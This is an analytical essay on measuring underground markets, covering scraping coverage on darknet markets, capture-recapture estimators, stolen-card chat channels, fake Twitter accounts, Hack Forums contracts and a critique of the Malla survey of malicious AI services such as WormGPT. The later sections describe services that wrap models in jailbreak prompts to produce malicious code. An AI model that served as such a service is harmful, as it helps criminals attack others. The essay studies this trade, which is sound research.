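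Cuevas and colleagues suggest that researchers could use these loss factors to calculate an upper bound for a newer market, if its buyers leave reviews at a similar rate. This is reasonable for inference loss, although its multiplier was 1.5 in March but 1.8 overall. It makes little sense for collection loss, which depends on how often and how thoroughly a particular team scraped a particular market.

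A multiplier from one market can be badly wrong for another. The US authorities' figure for AlphaBay, about $450 million, was only twice the estimate from scrapes, and multiplying that estimate by Hansa's 3.8 would give almost $850 million. The Hansa multiplier also mostly reflects drug sales. According to van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, digital items on Hansa sold for about $9 on average, compared with $153 for physical goods. Digital items made up about 35% of orders but only $1 million of the $33 million in revenue, so a method could miss nearly all digital sales without changing the multiplier much.

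Uncorrected estimates can also distort comparisons between markets. Cuevas and Christin list Hansa's revenue as $13.1 million in a table of eight markets, each scraped between 10 and 195 times. Hansa's actual sales were almost four times that figure, which was based on 14 scrapes. The table makes Hansa look barely larger than Pandora, a market of 2013 and 2014 with estimated sales of $12.2 million, based on 140 scrapes.

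### How often to scrape

Cuevas and colleagues used simulations to see how much a different scraping schedule would have helped. They generated artificial markets in which sellers posted, hid and deleted listings at rates taken from the Hansa database. A simulated scraper then picked public pages at random, up to a fixed number per scrape.

At one request a second, a single scrape on a randomly chosen day had a median coverage of 14%, and two scrapes on different days had a median of 31%. The theoretical maximums were 73% for one scrape and 84% for two. These medians are much lower than the 57% that an average real scrape of Hansa achieved for listings, because they measure the share of everything that appeared during the market's life. Hansa grew fastest at the end, so on a typical day most of its eventual listings and reviews did not exist yet. One request a second is also five times the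 rate the team used on the real market, and CAPTCHAs and temporary bans usually make such a speed impossible.

Each additional scrape added less coverage. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% took almost twice as many scrapes. Evenly spaced scrapes did about as well as randomly spaced ones, as long as they were not concentrated in the market's early days, when ten of the 14 real scrapes took place. Regular scraping matters more on markets that delete old reviews. Dream Market removed them after 150 days and the Russian-language market Hydra after 240, so a 13-month gap between scrapes of either market would have permanently lost some reviews.

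A scraper with a limited number of requests can also improve its coverage by choosing which pages to request. In simulations with six requests a minute and a scrape every 30 days, random selection gave an average coverage of 67%. Using three-quarters of the requests for the most reviewed listings, and the rest for pages not seen before, gave 77%. Using only a quarter for the most reviewed listings gave 64%. Favouring popular listings suits revenue estimates, since a few listings have most of the reviews. It would be a poor way to study typical prices, because the scrapes of Hansa already favoured cheap and popular listings.

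Some researchers have instead scraped for a few days and scaled up the result. Stinenbosch tested a version of this on his database, using reviews from a short window to estimate a month of orders. The estimates explained only 24% of the variation between listings. He also calculated lower and upper bounds on each seller's revenue, but the true figure fell between them for only 10% of sellers. Sales followed a weekly cycle that a window of a few days could not capture, and the market was growing.

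A single scrape can also go wrong without the researcher noticing. Dolliver's 2015 study of Silk Road 2 reported 1,834 items for sale. Demant, Munksgaard and Branwen (2016), in *A replication and methodological critique*, applied the same method to a second dataset, which contained at least 12,259 items. They found differences too large to explain except by problems with the method. They asked researchers to publish their error logs and the number of pages they download, which would make an incomplete scrape easier to spot.

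### Estimating unseen listings

Without a seized database, researchers usually estimate coverage from the overlap between scrapes. The two-scrape formula, which biologists call the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, gives the total as N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two scrapes and m is their overlap. Such estimates assume that every member of the population has an equal chance of capture. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists three other assumptions: the population stays the same between samples, marks are not lost or misidentified, and the samples are independent. Listing numbers satisfy the assumption about marks, but darknet markets tend to violate the rest.

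Consider an invented market with 1,000 listings, of which 200 are popular and 800 obscure. Each scrape captures 90% of the popular listings and 30% of the obscure ones, so it finds 180 + 240 = 420. The two scrapes have 162 popular listings in common (90% of 90% of 200) and 72 obscure ones (30% of 30% of 800), so m is 234. The estimated total is

N = 420 × 420 / 234 ≈ 754

which is about 25% too low. The researcher would think that each scrape had captured 56% of the market, when the true figure is 42%. If every listing had had the same 42% chance of capture, the overlap would have been about 176 and the formula would have given the right answer. The popular listings, caught twice, make the scrapes look more complete than they are. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they combine medical registers: *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious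 diseases* warns that if a case in one register is more likely to appear in another, the estimated total will be too low.

Turnover instead raises the estimate. Suppose each scrape captures a random half of a market with 1,000 listings, and between the scrapes sellers delete 300 listings and post 300 new ones. Each scrape finds 500. Of the first 500, 350 still exist when the second scrape runs, and it captures 175 of them. The estimate is 500 × 500 / 175, or about 1,430, although only 1,300 listings ever existed, and never more than 1,000 at once.

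Cuevas and colleagues compared this formula with two others on their simulated markets. The Schnabel estimator, which Soska and Christin had used, extends it to many scrapes:

N = Σ(CₜMₜ) / (ΣRₜ + 1)

Here Cₜ is the number of listings in scrape t, Mₜ is the number that earlier scrapes had already found, and Rₜ is the number in scrape t that were among them. It still assumes that no listings appear or disappear. The Jolly-Seber estimator drops that assumption and updates the total from one scrape to the next:

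Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁φₜ₋₁ + Bₜ₋₁

where φ is the estimated share of listings that survive until the next scrape and B is the number of new ones. The table shows the average error in the estimated number of listings, for scrapers limited to 2 or 20 requests a minute.

| Estimator | Every two weeks, 2 a minute | Every two weeks, 20 a minute | Quarterly, 2 a minute | Quarterly, 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
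| Lincoln-Petersen | 21.9% | 22.6% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Schnabel | 60.3% | 45.5% | 57.0% | 46.7% |
| Jolly-Seber | 50.1% | 8.1% | 40.1% | 33.8% |

Jolly-Seber did very well with frequent, thorough scrapes but badly with slow ones, for which the simple Lincoln-Petersen formula was better. Schnabel performed poorly throughout, which casts some doubt on Soska and Christin's estimate that ten or more scrapes captured around 90% of the reviews on large markets. However, their markets may have changed less between scrapes than the simulated ones did.

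Real errors could be larger than those in the table. The simulated scraper chose public pages at random, so popular listings were no more likely to be captured than obscure ones, whereas the real scrapes of Hansa clearly favoured popular listings. The simulations therefore did not test the error in the first example.

If a market numbers its listings in sequence, a researcher may not need an estimator. The highest listing number in the Hansa database was 123,969, within 1% of the number of listings it contained. Because these numbers appeared in web addresses, anyone who had opened one of the newest listings could have worked out roughly how many listings Hansa had ever had. The scrapes captured 61,248 listings, about 49% of the highest listing number, which is very close to the coverage that Cuevas and colleagues calculated from the police data.

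## Stolen cards and fake accounts: when advertisers do not deliver

On Hansa, researchers could eventually compare the public pages with records of what buyers had paid. Sellers on forums and chat channels usually take payment directly, nobody keeps a central record, and some sellers keep the money without delivering. Long before chatbots, researchers disagreed about whether advertisements in such places show a real trade, starting with advertisements for stolen payment cards.

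### Valuing stolen cards in chat channels

*An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) is based on 13 million public messages logged between January and August 2006. They came from about 113,000 usernames on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an older system of chat rooms, in channels where people offered stolen cards, bank logins and hacked computers. The researchers could not see private messages, which contained most details of any deals.

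Sellers often pasted card numbers into a channel as free samples, and Franklin and colleagues counted these. After removing duplicates they had 100,490 numbers, of which 87,143 passed the Luhn check, a test that catches mistyped card numbers. They multiplied this by $427.50, the median loss in complaints of card fraud to a US reporting centre:

87,143 × $427.50 ≈ $37.3 million

They then added $55.8 million in account balances that people had pasted, for a total of over $93 million.

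This total estimates what thieves might have taken from the people whose data appeared in the channels, not sales. It assumes that every card was active, every account was genuine and thieves emptied every account. The balances include $15.9 million labelled as mortgages, which are normally debts that a thief can't withdraw. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged they had probably overestimated the value of the posted data but thought the traders might have many more cards in reserve, so the $93 million is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

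Counting advertisements would not have worked either. On an average day, about 45,000 of the roughly 64,000 messages in the channels were repeats, mostly from scripts that posted the same advertisement at regular intervals.

Many participants also cheated one another. The channels' administrators ran a program that was supposed to look up a card's credit limit. When Franklin and colleagues read the source code of one such program, they found that it calculated an answer from the card number without looking anything up. They suspected that the administrators were using it to steal cards. Users had typed in 25,696 different cards, about a quarter of all the unique numbers in the data, so a good part of the $37 million may come from cards that the administrators were stealing from other thieves.

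Schneier (2007), in *Understanding the Black Market in Internet Crime*, liked the study but called its data extremely noisy. *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2007) noted that the study does not explain how the researchers chose their channels, which makes it hard to know whether other channels were similar.

### The market for lemons

Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), argued that advertisements in these channels are very weak evidence of trade. They asked why sellers would charge between 50 cents and $12 for cards that supposedly gave access to thousands of dollars. Their explanation drew on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which the seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer does not.

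1. Sellers know more than buyers. A seller knows whether he intends to deliver, how much money is in a stolen account, and how many other people he has sold it to.
2. Sellers gain by lying. A cheat gets paid without having to supply anything.
3. Honest sellers can't prove that they are honest. Anyone can alter a screenshot of a bank balance, and a seller who lets a buyer check a login can still sell it to someone else.
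4. Many sellers are cheats, because anyone with a username can join.
5. Nothing protects the buyer. Payments were irreversible, sellers gave no refunds, and a seller with a bad reputation could choose a new name.

If all five hold, buyers have to allow for the chance of getting nothing. When a working item is worth $100 to a buyer and the probability of delivery is 0.4, the purchase is worth

0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $0 = $40

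to a risk-neutral buyer, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome. A cautious buyer would pay even less.

A price of $40 then drives away honest sellers. For example, a market might have six cheats and four honest sellers, who need at least $20, $30, $45 and $60 to cover their costs. At $40, the two who need $45 and $60 leave. Only two of the remaining eight sellers deliver, so the purchase is now worth $25, and the seller who needs $30 leaves too. With one honest seller in seven, the value falls to about $14 and the last honest seller leaves. A scrape would still find six listings, but no buyer could get anything from them.

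Akerlof showed that a market can collapse even if every seller delivers something. Suppose quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above q and buyers would pay up to 1.5q, so both sides could gain from trading every item. But buyers can't observe q. At a price p, only sellers whose quality is below p will offer anything, so the average quality is p/2 and buyers will pay 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. Since this is less than p, nobody trades.

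Herley and Florêncio called the loss from cheating a "ripper tax", after the slang word for sellers who don't deliver. They illustrated it with a card that sells for $3.50. Victims of card fraud lost a median of $350, so if banks stop 90% of fraud, a working card is worth about $35 to a thief. If buyers want to double their money and a fraction q of sellers are cheats, then

$35 × (1 − q) − $3.50 = $3.50

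which gives q = 0.8, meaning that four out of five sales are fraudulent. For every 1,000 cards sold, cheats would make $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

The 80% figure depends heavily on how much fraud banks stop. If they stop 98%, a working card is worth only $7, and a buyer who wants to double his money would pay $3.50 even if every seller were honest. Low prices could therefore mean a lot of cheating, good fraud detection, or both. Herley and Florêncio acknowledged that nobody could measure the rate of cheating from existing studies, because none had observed a completed sale.

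Herley and Florêncio's criticism of market totals is stronger. Symantec (2008), a security company, added up the asking prices of everything it saw on offer and got $276 million. Cards made up $163 million of this, and Symantec put their potential value to thieves at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio objected that Symantec had counted every offer as a sale. They pointed to a spam campaign in which 350 million emails led to 28 purchases. If a quarter of the cards sold and buyers doubled their money, the resulting fraud would be about $82 million, and they thought even that was too high. Averages of asking prices have a similar problem, because a seller who asks a very high price and sells nothing still raises the average.

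The lemons argument also makes it harder to track supply through prices. Franklin and colleagues suggested that if demand is steady and the price of a hacked computer falls, more hacked computers must be available. But the price could also fall because buyers expect more cheating.

Herley and Florêncio argued that a buyer who finds an honest seller can keep dealing with him privately and avoid the tax. They therefore expected organised gangs to make most of the money in private, leaving the open channels to newcomers, cheats and people selling things they could not use themselves. If they were right, a total based on advertisements overstates the open trade and misses the private trade.

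They also argued that a market of honest sellers could not last, because a single cheat would have endless opportunities for profit. That is a good reason to expect some cheating, but how much depends largely on the third and fifth premises, which may hold in a chat channel but fail elsewhere.

### Fake Twitter accounts

The most direct way to find out whether sellers deliver is to buy from them. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) did this with fake Twitter accounts, which spammers buy in bulk. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought from 27 merchants over ten months, ordering every two weeks where they could. Ten merchants had their own websites, five advertised on forums and 12 used freelance job sites. The purchases cost just over $5,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013).

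Merchants fulfilled 140 of 144 orders, 70% of them within a day and 90% within three days. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and no merchant raised a price by more than 3 cents. This is very different from a market where four out of five sales are fraudulent.

The 97% success rate partly reflects how the researchers chose their merchants. They began with a test purchase and kept buying only from merchants whose accounts were good enough or who mattered enough to Twitter's spam problem. Nine merchants supplied 107 of the 140 orders. However, all 27 merchants delivered at least once, including those the researchers bought from only once.

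Some merchants delivered accounts but still cheated buyers. Eight included duplicates, 3,317 in all, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. To detect resale, Thomas and colleagues left the passwords unchanged and asked Twitter to watch for later logins. Someone logged in to 10% of the accounts after the sale, and 6% showed new activity that suggested the merchant had sold them again. Four merchants appeared to have resold nearly everything. Herley and Florêncio had warned that a buyer can check that a login works but not that he is the only one who has it. Buyers of resold AI logins and keys face the same problem.

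Twitter then intervened, and the results showed that buyers can learn little about a merchant's stock from a listing. Thomas and colleagues had written a program that recognised the merchants' accounts from patterns in their names and registration, and Twitter used it to suspend an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had created. The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants who seemed to have the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the accounts that arrived. Two weeks later, 54% of the accounts from new orders were already suspended.

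Asking prices did not rise noticeably during this time. At 4 cents an account, a buyer whose order was 90% dead would have paid 40 cents for each working account, unless the merchant replaced the dead ones. Two weeks later, a working account would have cost about 9 cents. Anyone tracking only the asking price would have missed a tenfold increase in the price of a working account.

Thomas and colleagues also estimated that the merchants had earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year. They estimated the number of sales from Twitter's records, not from advertisements. Those records contained several million accounts that matched the merchants' patterns, and the researchers counted an account as sold if it had posted or followed anyone. They then applied the lowest and highest prices each merchant had charged. An AI developer could make a similar estimate if it could recognise resold accounts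 in its own logs, but an outside researcher with only scraped advertisements could not.

These merchants had better reasons to deliver than the card sellers of 2006 did. A fake account costs little to make, a spammer who needs thousands of them is worth keeping as a customer, and a buyer can quickly tell whether a login works. Several merchants offered 48 hours of support, when buyers could ask for replacements. The researchers also paid partly through PayPal, where payments are easier to contest than those made in the irreversible currency common in the card channels.

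### Contracts on Hack Forums

In *Turning Up the Dial* (2020), Vu, Hughes and colleagues studied a much larger set of deals on Hack Forums, a popular hacking forum. In June 2018 the forum introduced a contract system, which Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, describes as an attempt to reduce scams. From March 2019 members had to use it for every deal. One member proposes a contract, and the other has 72 hours to accept. When both have done their part, they mark the contract as complete and can rate each other. Either can open a dispute if something goes wrong.

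A contract is better evidence of a trade than a listing, because it names two people who have discussed a particular deal. But fewer than half of the 188,236 contracts in the data were marked complete. The rest were still active, or the members had cancelled them, turned them down or let them expire. The table gives the outcomes for the main contract types.

| Contract type | Number | Complete | Incomplete | Disputed |
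|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 122,134 | 32.7% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Purchase | 22,403 | 53.1% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Exchange | 40,368 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| All contracts | 188,236 | 43.5% | 39.9% | 1.1% |

Counting every sale contract as a sale would give three times the number that both parties confirmed. The true figure is probably in between, since some members may have received their goods without marking the contract complete. The share of sellers who cheated may also be higher than the dispute rate of about 1%, because someone who loses $10 may not think a dispute is worth the trouble. Some of the incomplete contracts may be unreported cheating of this kind.

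Members kept the details of 88% of contracts private. Of the completed contracts that Vu and colleagues could read, about three-quarters involved exchanging one currency for another, such as PayPal for Bitcoin. Only about 10% involved accounts or licences, the category closest to AI logins. The records are therefore strong evidence that forum members completed deals with strangers, but much weaker evidence that sellers of software or accounts delivered what they described.

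The stated prices were also often wrong. Vu and colleagues checked all 163 public contracts worth more than $1,000, using ratings, advertisements and, where possible, public Bitcoin payment records. They confirmed the value of 82 and could not verify 11. The other 70 had a different value from the one stated, usually lower. In one case, a seller advertised a service at $1,000 and the buyer paid $200. Several values above $10,000 looked like typing errors. After these corrections, the completed public contracts were worth about $979,000 in total. Assuming that private contracts were worth at least as much on average as public ones, Vu and colleagues estimated that all completed contracts were worth at least $6.2 million.

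Even a matching Bitcoin payment isn't conclusive. Vu and colleagues warned that a dishonest member could find an unrelated payment of the right size and add it to a contract to improve his reputation.

### Escrow, bonds and fake reviews

Herley and Florêncio's fifth premise fails wherever buyers have some protection, such as the chance of a refund through escrow. Let V be the value of the item, d the probability of delivery, and r the share of failed orders that end in a refund. The most a risk-neutral buyer would pay is

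P = dV / (1 − (1 − d)r)

Without refunds, the $100 item that arrives 40% of the time is still worth $40. If escrow returns the money for 80% of failed orders, the buyer can pay up to $77 and still break even on average. Escrow should also increase the delivery rate d, because cheats have less reason to advertise where they seldom get paid. Hansa's $50.1 million in sales suggests that open criminal markets can support substantial trade.

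Escrow protects buyers less when they release the money early, as some did on Silk Road. It also only helps with problems that appear before the payment is released. It would not catch a login that stops working after a month, or a relay that answers every request with a cheaper model than the one advertised. Hack Forums had no official escrow service, so its members relied on records, ratings and disputes.

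Some markets require sellers to deposit a bond, which they lose if the operator finds they have cheated. A $500 bond should deter a seller of $90 subscriptions who expects to lose it after cheating one or two customers, but it won't deter one who can collect $540 from six customers before anyone complains.

Dispute boards make it harder to cheat many customers in a row. The old card channels had lists of known cheats, but these did little good because a seller could return under another name. A warning hurts a seller more when taking a new name means paying another bond or losing years of reviews. For researchers, a detailed complaint is evidence that somebody paid. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that sellers deliver, especially where they can delete complaints.

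Reviews weaken the lemons argument by helping buyers tell sellers apart. Suppose again that 40% of sellers are honest, and that 90% of honest sellers but only 10% of cheats have good reviews. The probability that a well-reviewed seller is honest is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

so the $100 item is worth about $86 from that seller. If fake reviews allow 60% of cheats to look good, the probability falls to 0.5 and the value to $50. If they allow 90%, the value is back to $40 and the reviews tell the buyer nothing.

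Franklin and colleagues had proposed that the authorities attack the card channels through their system for verifying sellers. Administrators gave trusted sellers a "verified" mark, which required only a few samples of good card data. An attacker could copy samples from one channel into another to get verified identities, then use them to take payments and deliver nothing. Attackers could also accuse honest sellers of cheating until they lost their status. Herley and Florêncio replied that the criminals were already using both tactics on one another.

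On Hack Forums, reputation seemed to affect trade. Newcomers with more negative ratings completed fewer contracts in the year after contracts became compulsory, although the same was not true of established members. This gives sellers a reason to obtain good ratings however they can. Some gave away free products, called "vouch copies", in return for favourable comments, and in February 2020 the forum added a separate type of contract for them. By June, the number of these contracts completed each month had grown by about 160%. The review proxy would count each of those comments as a sale.

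## The 2023 survey of malicious AI services: 25 listings among 13,353

*Malla*, a study by Lin and colleagues, was the first systematic attempt to collect and test malicious AI services, and it describes the models and prices of 2023. The earliest service the team found on sale, CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023 for ten of the forum's own tokens. Six of the nine services the team obtained ran on GPT-3.5 or older OpenAI models.

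### From search results to nine services

The team searched five darknet markets and four forums, choosing venues for malware and other cybercrime products rather than drug markets. The search covered 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. The team used a keyword tool to find 145 terms related to large language models, then scraped 13,353 listings that matched them. GPT-4 filtered these, and the researchers checked the text and images of those that remained. This left 25 listings, from five of the nine venues, for 14 services from 11 sellers. The team obtained nine of the services.

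About one listing in 534 was relevant. The 13,353 listings were keyword search results, so this proportion doesn't measure AI's share of underground trade. A longer keyword list would have returned more irrelevant listings and lowered the proportion, even with no change in the trade.

With only 25 listings, the researchers could extract prices by hand. But reading the listings that GPT-4 kept doesn't show how many it wrongly rejected, and a spot check of the rejected listings would not have helped much. When a check of n items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). If the researchers had read 300 rejected listings and found no AI services, the error rate could still have been 1%, which would mean about 133 missed listings, roughly five times as many as they found.

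The survey would have missed anything sold outside the sites it covered. In August 2023 DarkOwl saw several of the same names on other forums, and Sancho and Ciancaglini saw them on Telegram. All eight services that Sancho and Ciancaglini discussed by name are among the survey's 14. A capture-recapture estimate from the two lists would suggest that the 14 were nearly the whole market, but the lists probably overlap because both teams found the names getting the most attention.

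In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a follow-up with the same lead author, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched three of the forums for the names of uncensored models, collected 16,106 listings and kept 32. The increase from 25 to 32 is not evidence of growth, because the venues and search terms were different. Twelve of the 32 also offered no service for sale, only instructions from experienced users for setting up an uncensored model at home.

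Some accounts of the first study use a much larger number. Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, reported that the team had examined 212 "Mallas". Of these, 198 were chatbots that users had published on Poe and FlowGPT, two mainstream sites for sharing custom chatbots, and only 14 were commercial services. The public chatbots matter mainly as competition for the commercial services. The 73 on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 other chatbots chosen at random. A few very popular chatbots could account for much of that difference, and the team found the malicious ones through the site's search function, which may favour popular results.

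### Prices without a common unit

The 14 services used four kinds of price.

| Unit | Asking prices |
|---|---|
| One month | EscapeGPT $64.98, DarkBARD $80, DarkBERT $90, XXXGPT $90, FraudGPT €90, WormGPT €109, BadGPT $120, BLACKHATGPT $199 |
| Single payment | Evil-GPT $10, WolfGPT $150 |
| Bundle of messages | DarkGPT $0.78 for 50, FreedomGPT $10 for 100 |
| Forum tokens | CodeGPT 10, MakerGPT 10 |

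Lin and colleagues summarise these prices as a range from $5 to $199 a month. No price in their table is $5, although the figure may be their conversion of ten forum tokens. The range also combines one-time payments with monthly fees.

BadGPT cost $120 a month and DarkGPT about 1.6 cents a message, so BadGPT was cheaper only for customers who sent more than about 7,700 messages a month, or over 250 a day. The next table gives the monthly cost of four services at different levels of use, assuming the subscriptions had no message limits.

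| Service | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $1.56 | $15.60 | $156 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 | $64.98 | $64.98 |
| BadGPT | $120 | $120 | $120 |

DarkGPT is the cheapest of the four services for a customer who sends 1,000 messages, but it costs more than twice as much as EscapeGPT for a customer who sends 10,000. Any average price for the market therefore depends on an assumption about how much customers use the services. Even per-message prices don't distinguish a one-line question from a request for a long program.

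Single payments are even harder to convert to a monthly price, because the buyer doesn't know how long the product will last. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT were source code that sent requests to two OpenAI models, so buyers probably also had to pay OpenAI or find someone else's key. OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024, 160 days after Sancho and Ciancaglini saw WolfGPT advertised and 148 days after they saw Evil-GPT advertised. Unless the sellers updated the code, WolfGPT cost the equivalent of about $29 a month and Evil-GPT about $2.

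The missing unit also affects the paper's claims about quality. Lin and colleagues say that WolfGPT cost less than FreedomGPT and performed better. It did perform better in their tests, but its $150 price was lower than FreedomGPT's only for a customer who sent more than 1,500 messages. They also suggest that services based on jailbreak prompts were often cheaper than those based on specially trained models. Their cheap examples, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, charged in tokens. XXXGPT, which also used a jailbreak prompt, cost $90 a month, the same as DarkBERT.

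The table also hides some variation by listing only one price for each service. It lists DarkBARD at $80 and DarkBERT at $90, but Sancho and Ciancaglini saw them on Telegram for $100 and $110. DarkOwl found that the seller of several of these services was offering 12 months of a "ChatGPT Fraud Bot" on Kingdom Market for $70, or less than $6 a month.

Pricing units were no more uniform in the follow-up study. Lin and colleagues looked at 52 web applications that ran uncensored models, most of them for erotic role-play. Eighteen sold credits that customers spent on each query, 19 sold subscriptions, and the rest were free.

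### The $399 worm

Lin and colleagues also compared the prices of AI services and conventional malware. On a forum, they found a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, for $399, twice the price of BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive AI service in their data. From this they concluded that AI services were a notably cheaper source of malicious code.

The worm's $399 price appears to be a one-time payment, however, while BLACKHATGPT's $199 was for one month. Two months of BLACKHATGPT would have cost $398, about the same as the worm. DarkBARD, at $80 a month, would have cost as much after five months, and EscapeGPT after a little over six. BLACKHATGPT's price is also not good evidence of what malicious code costs, because the team paid for access and never received it.

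The choice of worm affects the price comparison even more than the choice of period. A single listing at $399 can't represent the price of conventional malware, and nobody knows whether anyone paid it. Van Wegberg and colleagues' estimates for darknet markets between 2011 and 2017 work out to about $24 per malware sale, and every monthly subscription in the table looks expensive by comparison.

The products also differ. The worm was supposedly a finished program, whereas a subscriber had to request code that might not work. In one test, the team tried the nine services it had obtained by requesting programs that exploited five known security flaws. About half of the 125 responses contained code that compiled, and only seven (5.6%) contained code that exploited a flaw in a simulated target. Six of those seven came from XXXGPT. A fair comparison would need the cost of a working program, including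 the buyer's time, and that cost would vary greatly between services with similar subscription prices.

### Small counts and repeated sellers

Lin and colleagues report that the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023. This count probably refers to services rather than listings, because it matches the release dates in their table, which shows two services released in April, four in July and six in August, plus two undated. The starting figure is slightly uncertain because Sancho and Ciancaglini date WormGPT's public release to June, not July.

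If the 12 launches had been independent and equally likely to fall on any day from April to August, the probability of ten or more falling in the last two months by chance would be about 0.3%. But the launches were not independent. DarkOwl found a single seller advertising FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT, and counting those three as one launch raises the probability to a little over 1%. Other sellers were reacting to the same publicity. Evil-GPT's seller advertised it as the best alternative to WormGPT, and WolfGPT's seller advertised it as the alternative to both WormGPT and FraudGPT.

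The count is good evidence that more sellers entered the market that summer, but it can't be used to estimate a growth rate. None of the dated services came out after August, although the search continued until 12 October. If the number of services had continued to grow sixfold every two months, there would have been 72 by the end of October and 432 by the end of the year. In slides for a conference in August 2024, Lin and colleagues named seven newer services. These were examples, not a new count, but they don't suggest that the surge continued. In the forum data of Hughes and colleagues, sellers kept advertising new services until late 2024, while discussion of them declined from early that year.

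One seller posted 11 of the 25 listings, on Abacus Market and Kingdom Market, so the listings contain less information than their number suggests. Two listing titles on these markets end with "1 month" and "6 month", so sellers there may have posted the same product separately for each subscription length. The paper's average of 1.27 listings per seller appears to be the 14 services divided by the 11 sellers. The 25 listings average 2.27 per seller, or 1.4 without the largest seller.

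Survey statisticians deal with this kind of repetition by calculating an effective sample size:

nₑ = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)² / (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²)

where n₁ is the number of listings from the first seller, and so on up to seller k. If each of the 11 sellers had posted the same number, the effective sample size would be 11. Here one seller posted 11 listings and the other ten posted 14 between them, so the result is between 4.0 and 4.4, depending on how those 14 are divided. If each seller's listings are all alike, an average over the 25 listings is about as reliable as an average over four independent sellers. It is better to give each seller equal weight, which raises the sample size to 11, though that is still tiny.

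Outside researchers also can't easily check the count. Lin and colleagues released their code and much of their data, and they list three main results that others can reproduce with this material. These results cover the quality of the services' output, the identification of the underlying models and the recovery of hidden jailbreak prompts, but not the number of listings or their prices.

### Ten payments and three failures

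The team bought seven of the nine services it obtained and received free copies of the other two. It also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, which, according to their websites, would arrive automatically by email once the cryptocurrency payment cleared. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked about its capabilities and performance, and refused to sell. The paper doesn't explain what happened with DarkBARD, the remaining service.

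Three of the ten payments therefore failed, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more failures in ten payments would occur only about one time in 40, as would three or fewer if the rate were 65%. The interval excludes the 80% cheating rate that Herley and Florêncio calculated in their stolen-card example. It also excludes the 3% failure rate among Thomas and colleagues' Twitter merchants, although that team had mostly reordered from merchants who had already delivered.

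This calculation wrongly treats the ten payments as independent draws from a large market. DarkOwl reported that one seller had advertised both WormGPT and FraudGPT, and the addresses in Lin and colleagues' references show that both payment pages were on the same host. Many unrelated shops can share a host, so this is weak evidence that the team paid the same person twice. If the team did, two of nine sellers failed to deliver, and the interval becomes roughly 3% to 60%. Estimating a 30% failure rate to within ten percentage points would require about 80 independent sellers, more than seven times as many as the study found.

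The team obtained only three of the eight services that charged by the month, but all six of the others. If the form of payment made no difference to delivery, the chance that all five missing services would be subscriptions would be only about 3%. That is suggestive at best, since anyone looking for a pattern among 14 services will probably find one. A plausible reason for the difference is that a subscription seller has to keep a service running, whereas CodeGPT and MakerGPT consisted of jailbreak prompts, and Evil-GPT and WolfGPT of source code, all of which a seller can copy at no cost.

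If the team paid one month's asking price for each subscription, about half the money went to sellers who sent nothing, even though only three of the ten payments failed. The failed payments cost about $418 at $1.10 to the euro, and the successful ones cost between about $345 and $435, plus 20 forum tokens.

A refusal is harder to interpret. DarkBERT's seller may have had a working service and reasonably feared the police, but a seller with nothing to deliver would also have had good reason to end a conversation about performance. Counting the refusal as a success or a failure would therefore be a guess.

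The listing pages showed none of these problems, and the team found no reports of scams there. In separate discussions, forum users reported paying for WormGPT and receiving nothing, and others described FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD as scams. In August 2023, DarkOwl saw a member of XSS, a mainly Russian-speaking forum, warning others not to buy FraudGPT. A program that saved only the sale threads would have missed these complaints. Researchers need to search whole forums for each service's name, then check that the complaint and the listing concern the same seller.

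The age of a seller's account was not much help in judging reliability either. Most sellers had registered after February 2023 and seemed to use their accounts only to promote AI services, so they had little reputation to lose. The forum account that advertised WormGPT was older, dating from January 2021, but the team's payment through a WormGPT website failed, and the paper doesn't establish whether the account's owner also ran the website.

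### Listings that outlived the services

In March 2024, only four of the nine services that the team had obtained still worked, but 24 of the 25 listings were still online. Counting listings alone would have made the market look almost unchanged.

Most of the services with known release dates had launched in July or August 2023, roughly seven months earlier. If services stop working at a constant rate, having four of nine still working after seven months implies that half stop within about six months. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample is small. The 95% interval for the share still working is 14% to 79%, which corresponds to a half-life of between two and a half and 20 months.

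Three of the five services that stopped working, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT, may have done so because they all depended on models that OpenAI retired in January 2024. Lin and colleagues had also reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, so the study may have led to some closures. Any such effect was uneven, since a demonstration version of XXXGPT stayed on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024 despite breaking the site's rules.

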